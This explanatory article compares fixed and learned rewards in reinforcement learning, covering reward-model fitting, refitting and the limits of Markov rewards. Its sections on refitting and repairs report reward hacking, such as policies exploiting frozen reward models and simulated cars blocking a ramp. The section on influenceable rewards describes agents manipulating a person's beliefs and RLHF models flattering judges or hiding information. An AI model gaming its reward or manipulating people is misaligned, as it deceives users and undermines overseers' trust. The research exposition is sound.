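# Fixed reward functions and learned reward models in reinforcement learning: what each can express

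## What is a reward function, and what is a reward model?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a high reward. The reward is a number, and a reward function is the rule that assigns this number to what the agent does or brings about. People can write this rule before training and leave it unchanged, which gives a fixed reward. Or they can collect judgements, usually by asking someone which of two pieces of work is better, and fit an adjustable function to them, which gives a reward model. Developers of language models use both. They can often check mathematics or code automatically, so a fixed reward is enough. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), an overview of the field, gives summaries and poems as typical work for a reward model, since nobody has a formula for a good poem.

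### States, actions, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step, the agent is in a state (its current situation, such as a chess position or the text of a user's request) and takes an action (such as a move or a reply). It then receives a reward and enters a new state. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each action available in each state. An episode is a run from a starting state to a final one.

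Training does not aim at the largest next reward. It aims at the largest return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards in order, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Take a robot in a corridor of four cells, with a puddle in cell 3 and a charging station in cell 4, where the episode ends. The robot can step left or right, and a step left in cell 1 only bumps it against the wall and leaves it in cell 1. Its designer has written down a reward for each cell that it steps into or stays in:

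| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0 | −1 | 10 |

The robot starts in cell 1, steps right three times, and collects rewards of 0, −1 and 10. With γ = 0.9 the return is 0 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 7.2. If it bumps into the wall once before setting off, the same rewards arrive one step later and the return drops to 6.48. Discounting therefore gives the shorter route a higher return, even though no entry in the table depends on speed.

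How strongly discounting favors a shorter route depends on γ. In one of Murphy's examples, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so a robot two cells away from the charger has nothing to guide it there. At γ = 1, delay does not reduce the reward's value, so a detour is as good as the direct route as long as the robot eventually arrives.

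A language model fits the same scheme. When it answers a single request, the request is the state, the whole response is one action, and the episode then ends. The return is therefore a single reward, and the discount has no effect. Episodes are longer when the model uses tools or holds a conversation, and a reward may then arrive many steps after the action that led to it.

### Three fixed rewards

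The corridor has a reward table, which is a fixed reward that lists one number for every state, or for every state and action. Tables suit small problems. Chess has far too many positions to list, but its reward can be written as a short rule that gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end.

Video games come with a rule of this sort built in. The agent's designer can set the reward at each step to the change in the game score. If the score reads 0, 50, 50 and then 250, the rewards are 50, 0 and 200, which add up to the final score if they are not discounted.

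A checker is a fixed program that computes the reward. In mathematics, it may compare the agent's final answer with an answer key. For code, it can run unit tests, which give a program a known input and check for the right output. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) formalizes this. Each programming problem has a finite set of tests, and running a program on one test yields 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. These results can be combined into a binary reward, which depends only on whether the program passes every test, or a pass-rate reward, which is the fraction of tests it passes.

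Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the agent's program works except when the list is empty, so it passes four tests out of five. Its pass-rate reward is 0.8 and its binary reward is 0, the same as for a program that does not run at all. The binary reward is conventional, but it gives the agent little feedback while most attempts fail. The pass-rate reward gives denser feedback, but it also rewards programs that do not work.

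Either way, the reward comes from running the program, which is a considerable advantage for code. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends rewards based on execution whenever tests are available, on the grounds that a program's correctness ultimately depends on its behaviour. But the reward can be no more thorough than the tests. If none of the five tests had used an empty list, the faulty program would have earned the full reward, and would have kept earning it throughout training, because training doesn't change a fixed reward.

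### Reward models

Most people would find it hard to say what makes a letter of condolence good, and harder to write those qualities into a program, but shown two letters they can usually say which is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons like these to fit a reward model, then trains a policy on the model's scores. The reward model is a function with adjustable parameters that takes a prompt and a response and returns one score, which serves as the reward. An AI system can also make the comparisons instead of people.

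Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual way to build a reward model. Developers start with a language model, which already turns text into long lists of internal numbers, and add a small layer that converts the list at the end of the response into a single score. They then train the model on records that each contain a prompt, the response a judge chose and the response the judge rejected.

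No record contains a score, so the fitting needs some assumption that links scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It supposes that every item has a positive strength p, and that a judge prefers A to B with probability

P(A over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

An item with three times the strength of its rival wins three comparisons in four. Writing each strength as p = eʳ replaces it with a score r that may be any number, positive or negative, and dividing through by the first term gives

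P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two scores are equal. Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. Their strengths are e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, so the probability that a judge prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73.

To fit the model, developers look for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice they minimise a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice:

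loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

averaged over all the records. If the judge chose A in the example, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the judge chose B, it is 1.31. Each adjustment pushes the chosen score up and the rejected one down, with a force equal to the probability that the model gave to the other outcome. That is 0.27 when the judge chose A and 0.73 when the judge chose B, so surprising choices move the scores more.

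Lambert points out that maximising the average probability is a different objective from maximising the average log-probability. Suppose 100 judges compare A and B, and 73 choose A. The loss above, which uses the logarithm, is lowest when the gap between the scores is log(73/27), almost exactly 1, and the fitted model then predicts a 73 per cent chance that a judge chooses A. Without the logarithm, the average probability keeps rising as the gap grows, so the fit would push the scores apart without limit and the predicted chance would approach 100 per cent.

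All of these formulas depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 1002 and 1001 give the same 0.73 as scores of 2 and 1, so a reward model's score means nothing by itself. Because the two responses in a record answer the same prompt, the data also do not determine how scores for different prompts compare.

This is harmless for a single request, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which response is best. In longer episodes, it may change the best policy. If we add 1 to every entry in the corridor's table, the walk to the charger returns 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 11 = 9.91. Bumping against the wall for ever now earns 1 at every step, which returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the best policy never reaches the charger. Comparisons between cells are the same under both tables, so anyone who uses a fitted reward where episodes vary in length has to choose the constant on other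 grounds.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that every item has a score on a single scale, so it cannot represent a judge who consistently prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

### What a reward model can become

The function class of a reward model is the set of all reward functions it can become by changing its parameters. Fitting can only choose from this set. For example, a toy model might take one feature (a measured quantity), the length of the response in words, and multiply it by one adjustable weight. Its function class is the set of straight lines through zero.

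Whether that is enough depends on the true reward, the function that would score responses exactly as the people setting the task want. If the true reward lies inside the function class, the problem is realizable, as it is for the toy model when judges value every extra word equally. If it lies outside, the model is misspecified, as when judges like responses of 200 words best and mark down anything shorter or longer. (Murphy uses "misspecified" in a looser sense, for a reward whose maximisation turns out not to be what the user wanted. A hand-written reward can go wrong in that way with no function class involved.)

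Approximation error is the error of the best function in the class, and more data cannot remove it. Suppose judges rate 200-word responses one point above responses of 100 and 300 words, and compare all three lengths equally often. The best straight-line fit of reward to length is flat. It predicts an even split between a 200-word response and one of either other length, but the judges choose the 200-word response 73 per cent of the time.

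Fitting the model to limited, noisy data adds estimation error. Even if the true gap between two responses is 1, ten comparisons can easily split six to four, which makes the best-fitting gap log(6/4), or 0.41. With ten thousand comparisons, the fitted gap would normally be within about 0.05 of the true one. Large models can also fit chance patterns in a small data set, and Lambert reports that the most common practice is to go through the comparisons only once to avoid this.

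### Tables are functions too

A reward table is a function, and it can be learned as well as fixed. The corridor's table takes a cell and returns a number. To learn it, a designer could treat its four entries as parameters, ask people to compare pairs of cells, and fit the entries with the Bradley–Terry loss. The function class would then contain every possible table for the corridor, so the approximation error would be zero for any true reward that depends only on the cell.

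This stops working when the table gets large. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments in which it processes text) can produce about 10⁴⁷⁰ different responses of 100 tokens, far too many to list or judge individually. A checker avoids this problem by computing a verdict for each response. A reward model also computes its scores, and it does so from features that many responses share. Training it on one comparison therefore changes the scores of other responses, including ones that no judge has seen.

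Fixed and learned rewards therefore differ in how people obtain the numbers and in whether new evidence can revise them, even when both score the same thing. For example, a fixed reward can check the final answer to a mathematics problem against an answer key. Lambert also describes outcome reward models, which developers fit to solutions labelled correct or incorrect, and which then estimate the probability that a new solution is correct without using a key. More labels can change that estimate, but the result from the key changes only if somebody rewrites the key. In the corridor example, if the puddle dries up, the hand-written −1 stays until the designer edits it. A fitted value for cell 3 would move towards those for cells 1 and 2 if somebody refitted the model with new comparisons.

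## What changes when the reward is learned instead of fixed in advance?

A designer sets the numbers in a fixed reward, while a reward model learns them from people's judgements. This matters when the agent does something nobody anticipated. A reward table has no entry for a state its designer left out, and a checker applies the same rule to every input, whether or not the rule suits it. A reward model extrapolates from its training comparisons, so it also scores inputs unlike any its judges saw.

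Fixed and learned rewards also make different kinds of error. A fixed reward errs when its rule is wrong, and anyone who reads the rule can in principle find the fault. A reward model's scores are estimates, and reading its parameters won't show where they are wrong. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error on 1,098 solutions to mathematics problems, half of them correct. It compared Math-Verify, a checker that extracts the final answer and matches it against a key, with Qwen3-4B, a small language model asked to make the same judgement.

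| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (checker) | 345 of 549 | 15 of 549 |
| Qwen3-4B (language model) | 543 of 549 | 58 of 549 |

The checker rejected more than a third of the correct solutions, which Hong and colleagues attribute to answers in formats its rules do not cover. But when it accepted a solution, it was right 96 per cent of the time. The language model rejected only six correct solutions but accepted almost four times as many wrong ones.

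A programmer can fix the checker by adding the missing formats, and the fix holds for every answer written in those formats. Developers can't edit a reward model that precisely, so they have to collect more judgements and refit it, which may also change scores that were already right.

### Two meanings of "dynamic"

Fixed rewards and learned reward models both respond to context, although people sometimes call reward models dynamic for this reason. In the corridor with the puddle, a step to the right earns −1 from cell 2 and 10 from cell 3, and an answer key lists a different answer for every problem. Similarly, a reward model can score "See you at six" highly as a reply to a dinner invitation and poorly as a reply to an algebra question.

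"Dynamic" can also mean that developers refit the reward model while the agent is training. The same response to the same prompt may then score 2 early in training and 1 later.

Many reward models respond to context but don't change while the policy trains. Developers fit them once, freeze their parameters and train a policy on their scores. A frozen reward model always gives the same input the same score. If all its scores could be written out in a table, training against the table would work in exactly the same way, even though the scores originally came from human judgements. If the model overrates a certain kind of response, it will keep overrating it until training ends, however many such responses the policy produces.

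### Acting, asking and refitting

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, refitted the reward model throughout training. They trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games without giving them the true reward, using a loop of three processes that ran side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more of the reward that the current model predicts.
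2. The system picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person watches a pair and marks one clip as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare.
3. The system refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, and the agent carries on with the new version.

The model scores single moments but the person compares whole clips, so Christiano and colleagues added up the predicted rewards within each clip and applied the Bradley–Terry formula to the totals. If one clip totals 3 and the other totals 1, the formula gives an 88 per cent chance that the person prefers the first. They also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, because people make some mistakes even when the answer is obvious. This lowers the prediction to 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 84 per cent.

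To choose the clips, they fitted several reward models to different samples of the comparisons and picked the pairs on which the models disagreed most, although this made performance worse in some tasks. They asked for comparisons most often at the start of training and less often later, so the agent had a usable reward early and some comparisons were left for situations it would only reach later.

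In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. In Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, some agents did as well as those trained on the true score, but the Qbert agent never got past the first level. The loop also trained a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no written reward, using 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

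### Why early comparisons are not enough

Christiano and colleagues then collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout it. In place of a human judge, a program chose the clip with the higher true reward. Agents trained this way did poorly. In Pong, a video game version of table tennis, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

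Their explanation is that the agent's behaviour changes during training and leads it into situations that the early comparisons did not cover, so the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, for example, a beginner loses many points and wins few, so the model could probably learn little from the early clips about the value of scoring.

The toy reward model based on length has the same problem. Judges again rate 200 words one point above either 100 or 300, but the starting policy writes only responses of 100 and 200 words. Fitting the model to these comparisons gives a weight of 0.01 points per word, which is exactly right for the responses in the data. Training on this score makes the policy write longer responses. At 300 words, the model's score is one point higher than at 200, but the true reward is one point lower. More comparisons between 100 and 200 words would confirm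 the weight. Refitting the model to comparisons between 200 and 300 words would make the weight negative, and further training would move the policy back towards 200. No straight line is right for all three lengths, but refitting can keep the line roughly right for the responses the policy currently writes.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that if a reward model cannot represent the true reward exactly, fitting it to the starting policy's responses gives the best approximation only for those responses. A different policy would need a different approximation. If all the comparisons come from the starting policy, training may therefore miss the best policy, no matter how many comparisons it uses or how long it runs.

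Researchers have since seen the same drift in language models. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a reward model, trained on 10,000 attempts, that scores the individual steps of an agent's work. As the agent trained against it, the scores kept rising after the agent's success rate had peaked and begun to fall.

### Old experience carries old rewards

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. Each record includes the reward for that step, which goes out of date when the reward model is refitted. Suppose the puddle in the corridor dries up and the refitted model gives cell 3 a reward of 0. The buffer still holds earlier steps into cell 3 with a reward of −1. If old and new records are equally common, the agent learns from an average of −0.5, which matches neither version of the model.

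Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms that cope well with a changing reward and learn from fresh experience, so they had no large store of past experience to correct. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic, 2026) used an algorithm with a replay buffer, which stores past steps for reuse. The agent controlled the traffic lights at a simulated four-way junction. A language model, gpt-4.1-nano, read descriptions of two stretches of traffic and chose the one that better balanced carbon emissions against throughput, the number of vehicles getting through. The system collected new comparisons every 5,000 steps. Each time it updated the reward model, it recomputed the reward of every stored step, so the agent never learned from two versions of the reward at once.

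Relabelling makes the store consistent, but the reward still changes with each refit. For the first 20,000 steps, the agent learned more slowly than three agents with fixed rewards, and Zhao and colleagues suspect the changing reward was the cause. After 40,000 steps, it did better than the two agents rewarded for only throughput or only emissions, but slightly worse than the third, which was rewarded for a weighted sum of both. Throughput was similar under the learned reward and the weighted sum, but the junction emitted about 65 grams of carbon dioxide per second under the learned reward and about 60 under the weighted sum.

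Both rewards took work to produce. Zhao and colleagues had tried nine weights to find the best sum. The learned reward needed about 20,000 comparisons per run, which together cost 10 to 20 US cents, and the language model gave no preference in 44 per cent of them. The slower start may be a bigger drawback than the cost of the comparisons.

### Frozen and updated reward models compared

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a general shift from building reward models in isolation to updating them alongside the policy. The experiments behind this shift mostly use small language models, and their results depend heavily on how the updates work.

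Hong and colleagues trained policies on 10,000 mathematics problems with three rewards: the Math-Verify checker, a frozen reward model, and the same reward model with continual updates. Each update used one good and one bad solution to the same problem. The good solution was chosen at random from the policy's own attempts that the checker accepted. A language model made the bad one by altering the good one until it led to a wrong answer. The figures below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks for one policy, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

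| Reward used in training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 38.50 |
| Frozen reward model | 24.80 |
| Checker | 42.19 |
| Updated reward model | 42.69 |

Training against the frozen reward model left the policy much worse than no training. In runs with a second policy, rewards from the frozen model jumped to nearly 1.0 after about 120 steps, just as accuracy on one benchmark fell from 58 per cent to below 52. The policy had evidently found solutions that the frozen model scored too highly. Rewards from the updated model stayed at around 0.5.

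The updated model's accuracy on a separate set of solutions stayed at about 89.7 per cent throughout training, so the updates did not make it noticeably better at assessing solutions in general. They more likely corrected it on the solutions that the policy was producing at the time. These corrections relied on the checker, and training on the checker alone came within half a point of the best result. This is good evidence that updates can prevent a collapse where a reliable checker exists, but weaker evidence for work such as poetry, where there isn't one.

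Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, refitted reward models without a checker. In each of four rounds of RLHF, they collected new comparisons between the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges, so its scores counted as the true reward. They fitted reward models with only 70 or 160 million parameters to its comparisons.

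After one round, policies that had moved far from the starting policy had a negative true reward, but by the fourth round, policies that had moved equally far still had a positive true reward. The gap between the fitted reward model's scores and the true reward narrowed with each round but never closed, and improvement levelled off after about three rounds.

Fitting each new reward model to the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the latest batch. Restarting the policy from its original version in each round also helped. When Wolf and colleagues continued with the latest policy instead, it often failed to unlearn behavior it had learned under an earlier reward model. Correcting the reward model therefore does not automatically correct a policy already trained on the old one.

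Gains also appear in open-ended work. *EvoRS* (2026) revises its whole reward system in response to the policy's own outputs. Training with this method raised the policy's score on CoSER, a role-play benchmark, from 64.5 to 66.4, while a competing method that used rubrics (lists of grading criteria) lowered it to 62.0. In writing tasks, signs that the policy was exploiting its reward increased under both static and dynamic rubrics but stayed lower under *EvoRS*.

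Updating the reward model during training can also make things worse. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), simple updates pushed a reward model's accuracy down towards chance, and the policy performed worse than one trained with the frozen version. In a comparison on another policy, balancing the updates raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 15.4 to 16.7. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports similar instability in earlier methods that collect comparisons during training. Their performance dropped sharply after a number of batches. The paper's own method alternates between updating the reward model and the policy. It did better than RLHF with comparisons collected in advance, though a simulator supplied the preferences.

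How well refitting works also depends on where the new labels come from. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) studies agents that can collect an unintended bonus in the reward they observe. A reward model that kept fitting this observed reward would learn to predict the bonus. To avoid this, one baseline freezes the model after an initial period and trains the agent on its predictions. This was enough where the early data captured the true reward, but it failed where they did not, because freezing also prevents later data from correcting a bad estimate.

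### A learned correction to a hand-written reward

Designers often get most of a reward right and one part badly wrong. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the hand-written reward and learn only what to add to it:

repaired reward = hand-written reward + g

Here g is a neural network that assigns a reward correction to each step, and the correction is initially zero. In each round, the method trains a policy on the original reward plus the current g, collects comparisons between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's, and refits g to all the comparisons so far. The reference policy can be a rough imitation of a few human examples, since it only has to provide a useful contrast.

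Comparisons alone don't determine the correction g. Suppose the hand-written reward gives run A 12 points and run B 8, but the judge prefers B. Taking more than 4 points from A would put the runs in the right order, and so would adding more than 4 to B. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect hand-written rewards to go wrong mostly by overrating bad behaviour, so they add a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss that discourages any correction to the preferred run. The fit then tends to take points from A. A second penalty keeps g near zero on both runs when the hand-written reward already agrees with the judge. Both penalties fade over the rounds, so the comparisons can eventually override these assumptions.

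The method was tested on four simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In a traffic task, the reward is the average speed on a motorway, and self-driving cars maximise it by blocking the on-ramp so that no other cars can join. In a pandemic task, the reward leaves out the political damage lockdowns cause, so the policy keeps strict rules in place when infections are low. In an insulin task, the reward gives the cost of treatment priority over the patient's health. The last task is to water tomatoes in a small grid, where standing at a sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered. A program, rather than human judges, generated the preferences from the true reward, with some noise.

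Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their method with RLHF from scratch, with methods that hold the policy close to the reference policy, and with a simpler learned correction without the penalties or the comparisons with a reference policy. After two rounds, their method had a substantially higher true return than every alternative in three of the four tasks and matched RLHF from scratch in the traffic task. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in all four. These results are averages over three runs, and the advantage in the traffic task was not statistically significant.

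Both parts of the method contributed. Without the penalties, returns were lower and less stable in all four tasks, because the fit raised the reward for the reference policy's poor actions. Even with the penalties added, the simpler correction was less efficient than the full method, except in the traffic task. A repaired reward can still fail if training runs longer than it did during the repairs, as in the insulin task, where the policy eventually got worse.

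### When the agent can change the judge

Refitting corrects the reward model to match the judge's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the agent can change those preferences. In its formal model, a person has several possible states of mind, each with its own reward function, and the agent's actions can move the person from one to another.

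In one example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob dislikes them at first and rates the first exposure at −100. But that exposure turns him into a believer, who rates every further exposure at +100. If the agent's reward at each step is Bob's rating at that moment, two exposures total 0 and three total 100. In any episode longer than two steps, the best policy is to turn him into a believer and keep him one.

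Freezing the initial reward function prevents this if Bob starts out as a sceptic. But if he starts out as a believer and later comes to doubt the theories, the best policy under the frozen reward is to convert him back. Carroll and colleagues point out that periodic refitting may not help, because Bob the believer may ask for more of the same. A model refitted to his new answers could predict them perfectly, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the problem.

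RLHF for language models may have this problem even within a single response. People judge a response after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this can lead a model to flatter the judge, sound authoritative or hide information, if doing so persuades the judge to choose its response.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" examines eight ways to decide which of a person's preferences should count, including the preferences they have at the start, at the end or at each moment, and those they would have developed without the AI system. Each of the eight either allows influence that the person may not want or makes the agent too cautious. The reward values alone don't determine which way is right, since the same values can describe a different situation in which the influence seems desirable. One of the paper's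 own proposals allows a policy only if each of the person's possible reward functions rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. In the paper's example of a person named Bob, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing.

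## Which tasks can no table of step-by-step rewards express?

Refitting a reward model changes its scores, but for some tasks no set of scores would be right. Suppose a robot goes back and forth between two garden plots, A and B, starting in A. On every visit, it replants the plot with beans or corn. Its owner wants one plot of each crop and doesn't mind which plot gets which. A reward table for this robot has four entries, one for each crop in each plot. No four numbers can make both acceptable plans score higher than both unacceptable ones.

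The table is a Markov reward, meaning it depends only on the current step (the state, the action and the next state). A checker or a neural network that sees only the current step is also a Markov reward, so it can't express the tasks that no table can express.

### What it means to express a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a Markov reward can express. They needed a way to describe a task without mentioning reward, and they used three:

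- A set of acceptable policies. The designer accepts some policies and rejects the rest, as the robot's owner does.
- An ordering of policies. The designer may rank some policies as excellent, some as good and some as terrible. This can say more than a goal does. If the task is only to reach a goal quickly, walking into a fire is no worse than never leaving the start.
- An ordering of trajectories, which are records of the states and actions in a run of fixed length. For example, the designer may want the agent to reach the goal safely in under 30 steps, or at least a halfway point in under 20.

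All the policies here are deterministic, so each one fixes a single action for every state. The garden robot has four of them.

A Markov reward realises an ordering if the returns from the starting state are in the same order. To realise a set of acceptable policies, it must give all of them the same return and every other policy a lower one. Abel and colleagues also consider a more lenient standard, under which the acceptable policies may have different returns as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable policy. They prove that each of the three kinds of task includes cases that no Markov reward can realise.

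### Two plots and two crops

Their proof uses an environment with two states and two actions. The garden is the same problem, with plots as the states and crops as the actions. The robot is in plot A at the first step, the third, the fifth and so on, so with γ = 0.9 its discounted visits to A add up to 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + … = 5.26. Its discounted visits to B add up to 0.9 + 0.729 + … = 4.74. The rewards for planting beans and corn are a₁ and a₂ in plot A, and b₁ and b₂ in plot B.

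| Plot A | Plot B | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beans | Corn | 5.26a₁ + 4.74b₂ | Yes |
| Corn | Beans | 5.26a₂ + 4.74b₁ | Yes |
| Beans | Beans | 5.26a₁ + 4.74b₁ | No |
| Corn | Corn | 5.26a₂ + 4.74b₂ | No |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to 5.26(a₁ + a₂) + 4.74(b₁ + b₂), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies have the highest possible return, V, each pair's returns add up to 2V. Neither unacceptable policy can have a return above V, so both must have a return of V.

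The same argument applies to each plot. If "beans, then corn" and "corn, then beans" are both optimal, then beans and corn are both optimal choices in plot A and in plot B. Any combination of optimal choices is optimal, so planting beans in both plots or corn in both is also optimal.

This task can't be expressed under the lenient standard either, since two larger returns can't have the same total as two smaller ones. Some other tasks can be expressed only under the lenient standard. If the owner accepted anything except corn in both plots, a reward of 1 for beans and 0 for corn would give the three acceptable policies higher returns than the fourth. But those three couldn't all have the same return unless the fourth had it too. Abel and colleagues add that changing the discount factor, or how actions move the agent between the two states, doesn't make the original task expressible.

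Another of their examples is an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction but may choose which. Its state is its position, and it may start in any cell. If "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down" are all optimal, then all four directions are optimal in every cell. A policy that turns at every step is therefore also optimal, even though it fails the task.

The owner could avoid the problem by settling for one plan and rewarding only beans in plot A and corn in plot B. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that a Markov reward can make any single deterministic policy optimal. But they argue that this is not enough, because training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. With a reward of 1 for each of the two chosen plantings, beans in both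 plots returns 5.26, while corn in A and beans in B returns 0, even though the owner would be happy only with the second of these plans.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats the theorem as a limit on what one notation for goals, the Markov reward, can express. On this view, two utility functions mean the same thing if they produce the same preference ordering, and some orderings have no Markov reward that represents them.

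### Finding a reward or proving that none exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward whenever one exists. As in the garden, the return of any policy is a weighted sum of the table's entries, with the discounted visits as weights. The requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The algorithm uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising under such inequalities, to find the rewards that give the largest margin ε between the acceptable policies and the others. If this margin is above zero, the rewards realise the task; otherwise, no Markov reward does.

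For the garden, the requirements are:

return(beans, corn) = return(corn, beans) = V

return(beans, beans) + ε ≤ V

return(corn, corn) + ε ≤ V

Adding the last two lines gives return(beans, beans) + return(corn, corn) + 2ε ≤ 2V. Those two returns add up to 2V, so ε can't be positive.

Larger problems have too many policies for the algorithm to compare every pair. With 20 states and three actions, there are about 3.5 billion deterministic policies. The algorithm compares the acceptable policies only with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. In this example, each acceptable policy has at most 40. These comparisons are enough because any policy can become optimal through a series of improvements, each changing its action in one state. An unacceptable policy must pass through a neighbour on the way, and the acceptable policies are already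 better than every neighbour.

The algorithm is efficient only if the rewards can be any real numbers. If the designer restricts them to a few values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard for orderings of policies, so no known method is fast in every case.

To find out how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried. By default, the environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could express some of the sets. The share that could be expressed fell as the sets grew and as the policies in them became less alike, and it was higher under the lenient standard. These trends may be specific to the environments they used. Random sets of policies are also unlike most tasks people give agents, so the experiment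 is evidence that the problem goes beyond contrived examples, but weaker evidence of how often designers meet it.

Another experiment tested a reward that the algorithm had designed. An agent moved around a small grid with a goal and a fire, and 35 per cent of its moves slipped sideways. Both acceptable policies were extremely cautious, with the agent choosing a safe direction next to the fire and relying on slips to make progress. The agent quickly learned one of these policies with the designed reward, but settled on slightly different behaviour with the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire.

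### When the reward hypothesis is true

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which preferences would make it true. They define a goal as a preference between histories (sequences of observations and actions) or between gambles over histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some point on, the gamble it produces is always at least as good as the other's.

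Four of their conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility:

- Completeness: the preference ranks any two gambles, even if it ranks them as equally good.
- Transitivity: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: anyone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
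- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that meet these conditions have a utility function u, which gives every history a number so that better gambles have a higher expected utility. This already provides a reward of a kind, since each step can earn the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But that amount may depend on everything that happened earlier. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Let A and B be two possible futures, and put the same step t in front of both. Then

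u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)),

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. They prove that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when there is a Markov reward r for which

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every step t and history h. This is the usual return, except that the discount may vary from step to step.

The fifth condition allows a first step to shrink or remove the difference between two futures, but not to reverse it. The garden's owner breaks this condition, because corn in plot B is better after beans in plot A, and beans are better after corn. The condition tests whether a goal depends on memory of earlier steps. It seems wrong to read it as a test of whether the goal is reasonable, since wanting one of each is not irrational.

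Bowling and colleagues are less troubled by another of the 2021 counterexamples. In it, the designer accepts one policy and rejects another that acts differently only in a state neither policy reaches. The two policies produce identical histories, so on their definition nobody can prefer one to the other, and designers lose little if a reward can't express that preference.

### Limits, risks and open doors

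Skalse and Abate studied three kinds of task that are easier to recognise in practice. Some have several rewards at once, such as one for traffic throughput and another for low emissions. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if a weighted sum would give the same ranking. The weighted sum that Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic used for their traffic lights therefore qualifies. These don't, apart from trivial cases such as a limit that every policy meets:

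- maximising throughput once emissions are within a limit
- putting throughput first and using emissions only to break ties
- judging a policy by whichever reward it does worst on
- counting how many targets a policy reaches

A small example shows why a single reward can't express a limit on average emissions. Suppose the limit is 60, and one policy averages 10 units of throughput and 70 of emissions, while another averages 6 and 50. A controller that tosses a coin each morning to choose between them averages 8 and 60. It is the best of the three, because the first policy exceeds the limit and the second has less throughput. But under any single reward, its expected return is the average of the other two policies' returns, so it can't be higher than both. This is one argument for giving agents several rewards instead of one.

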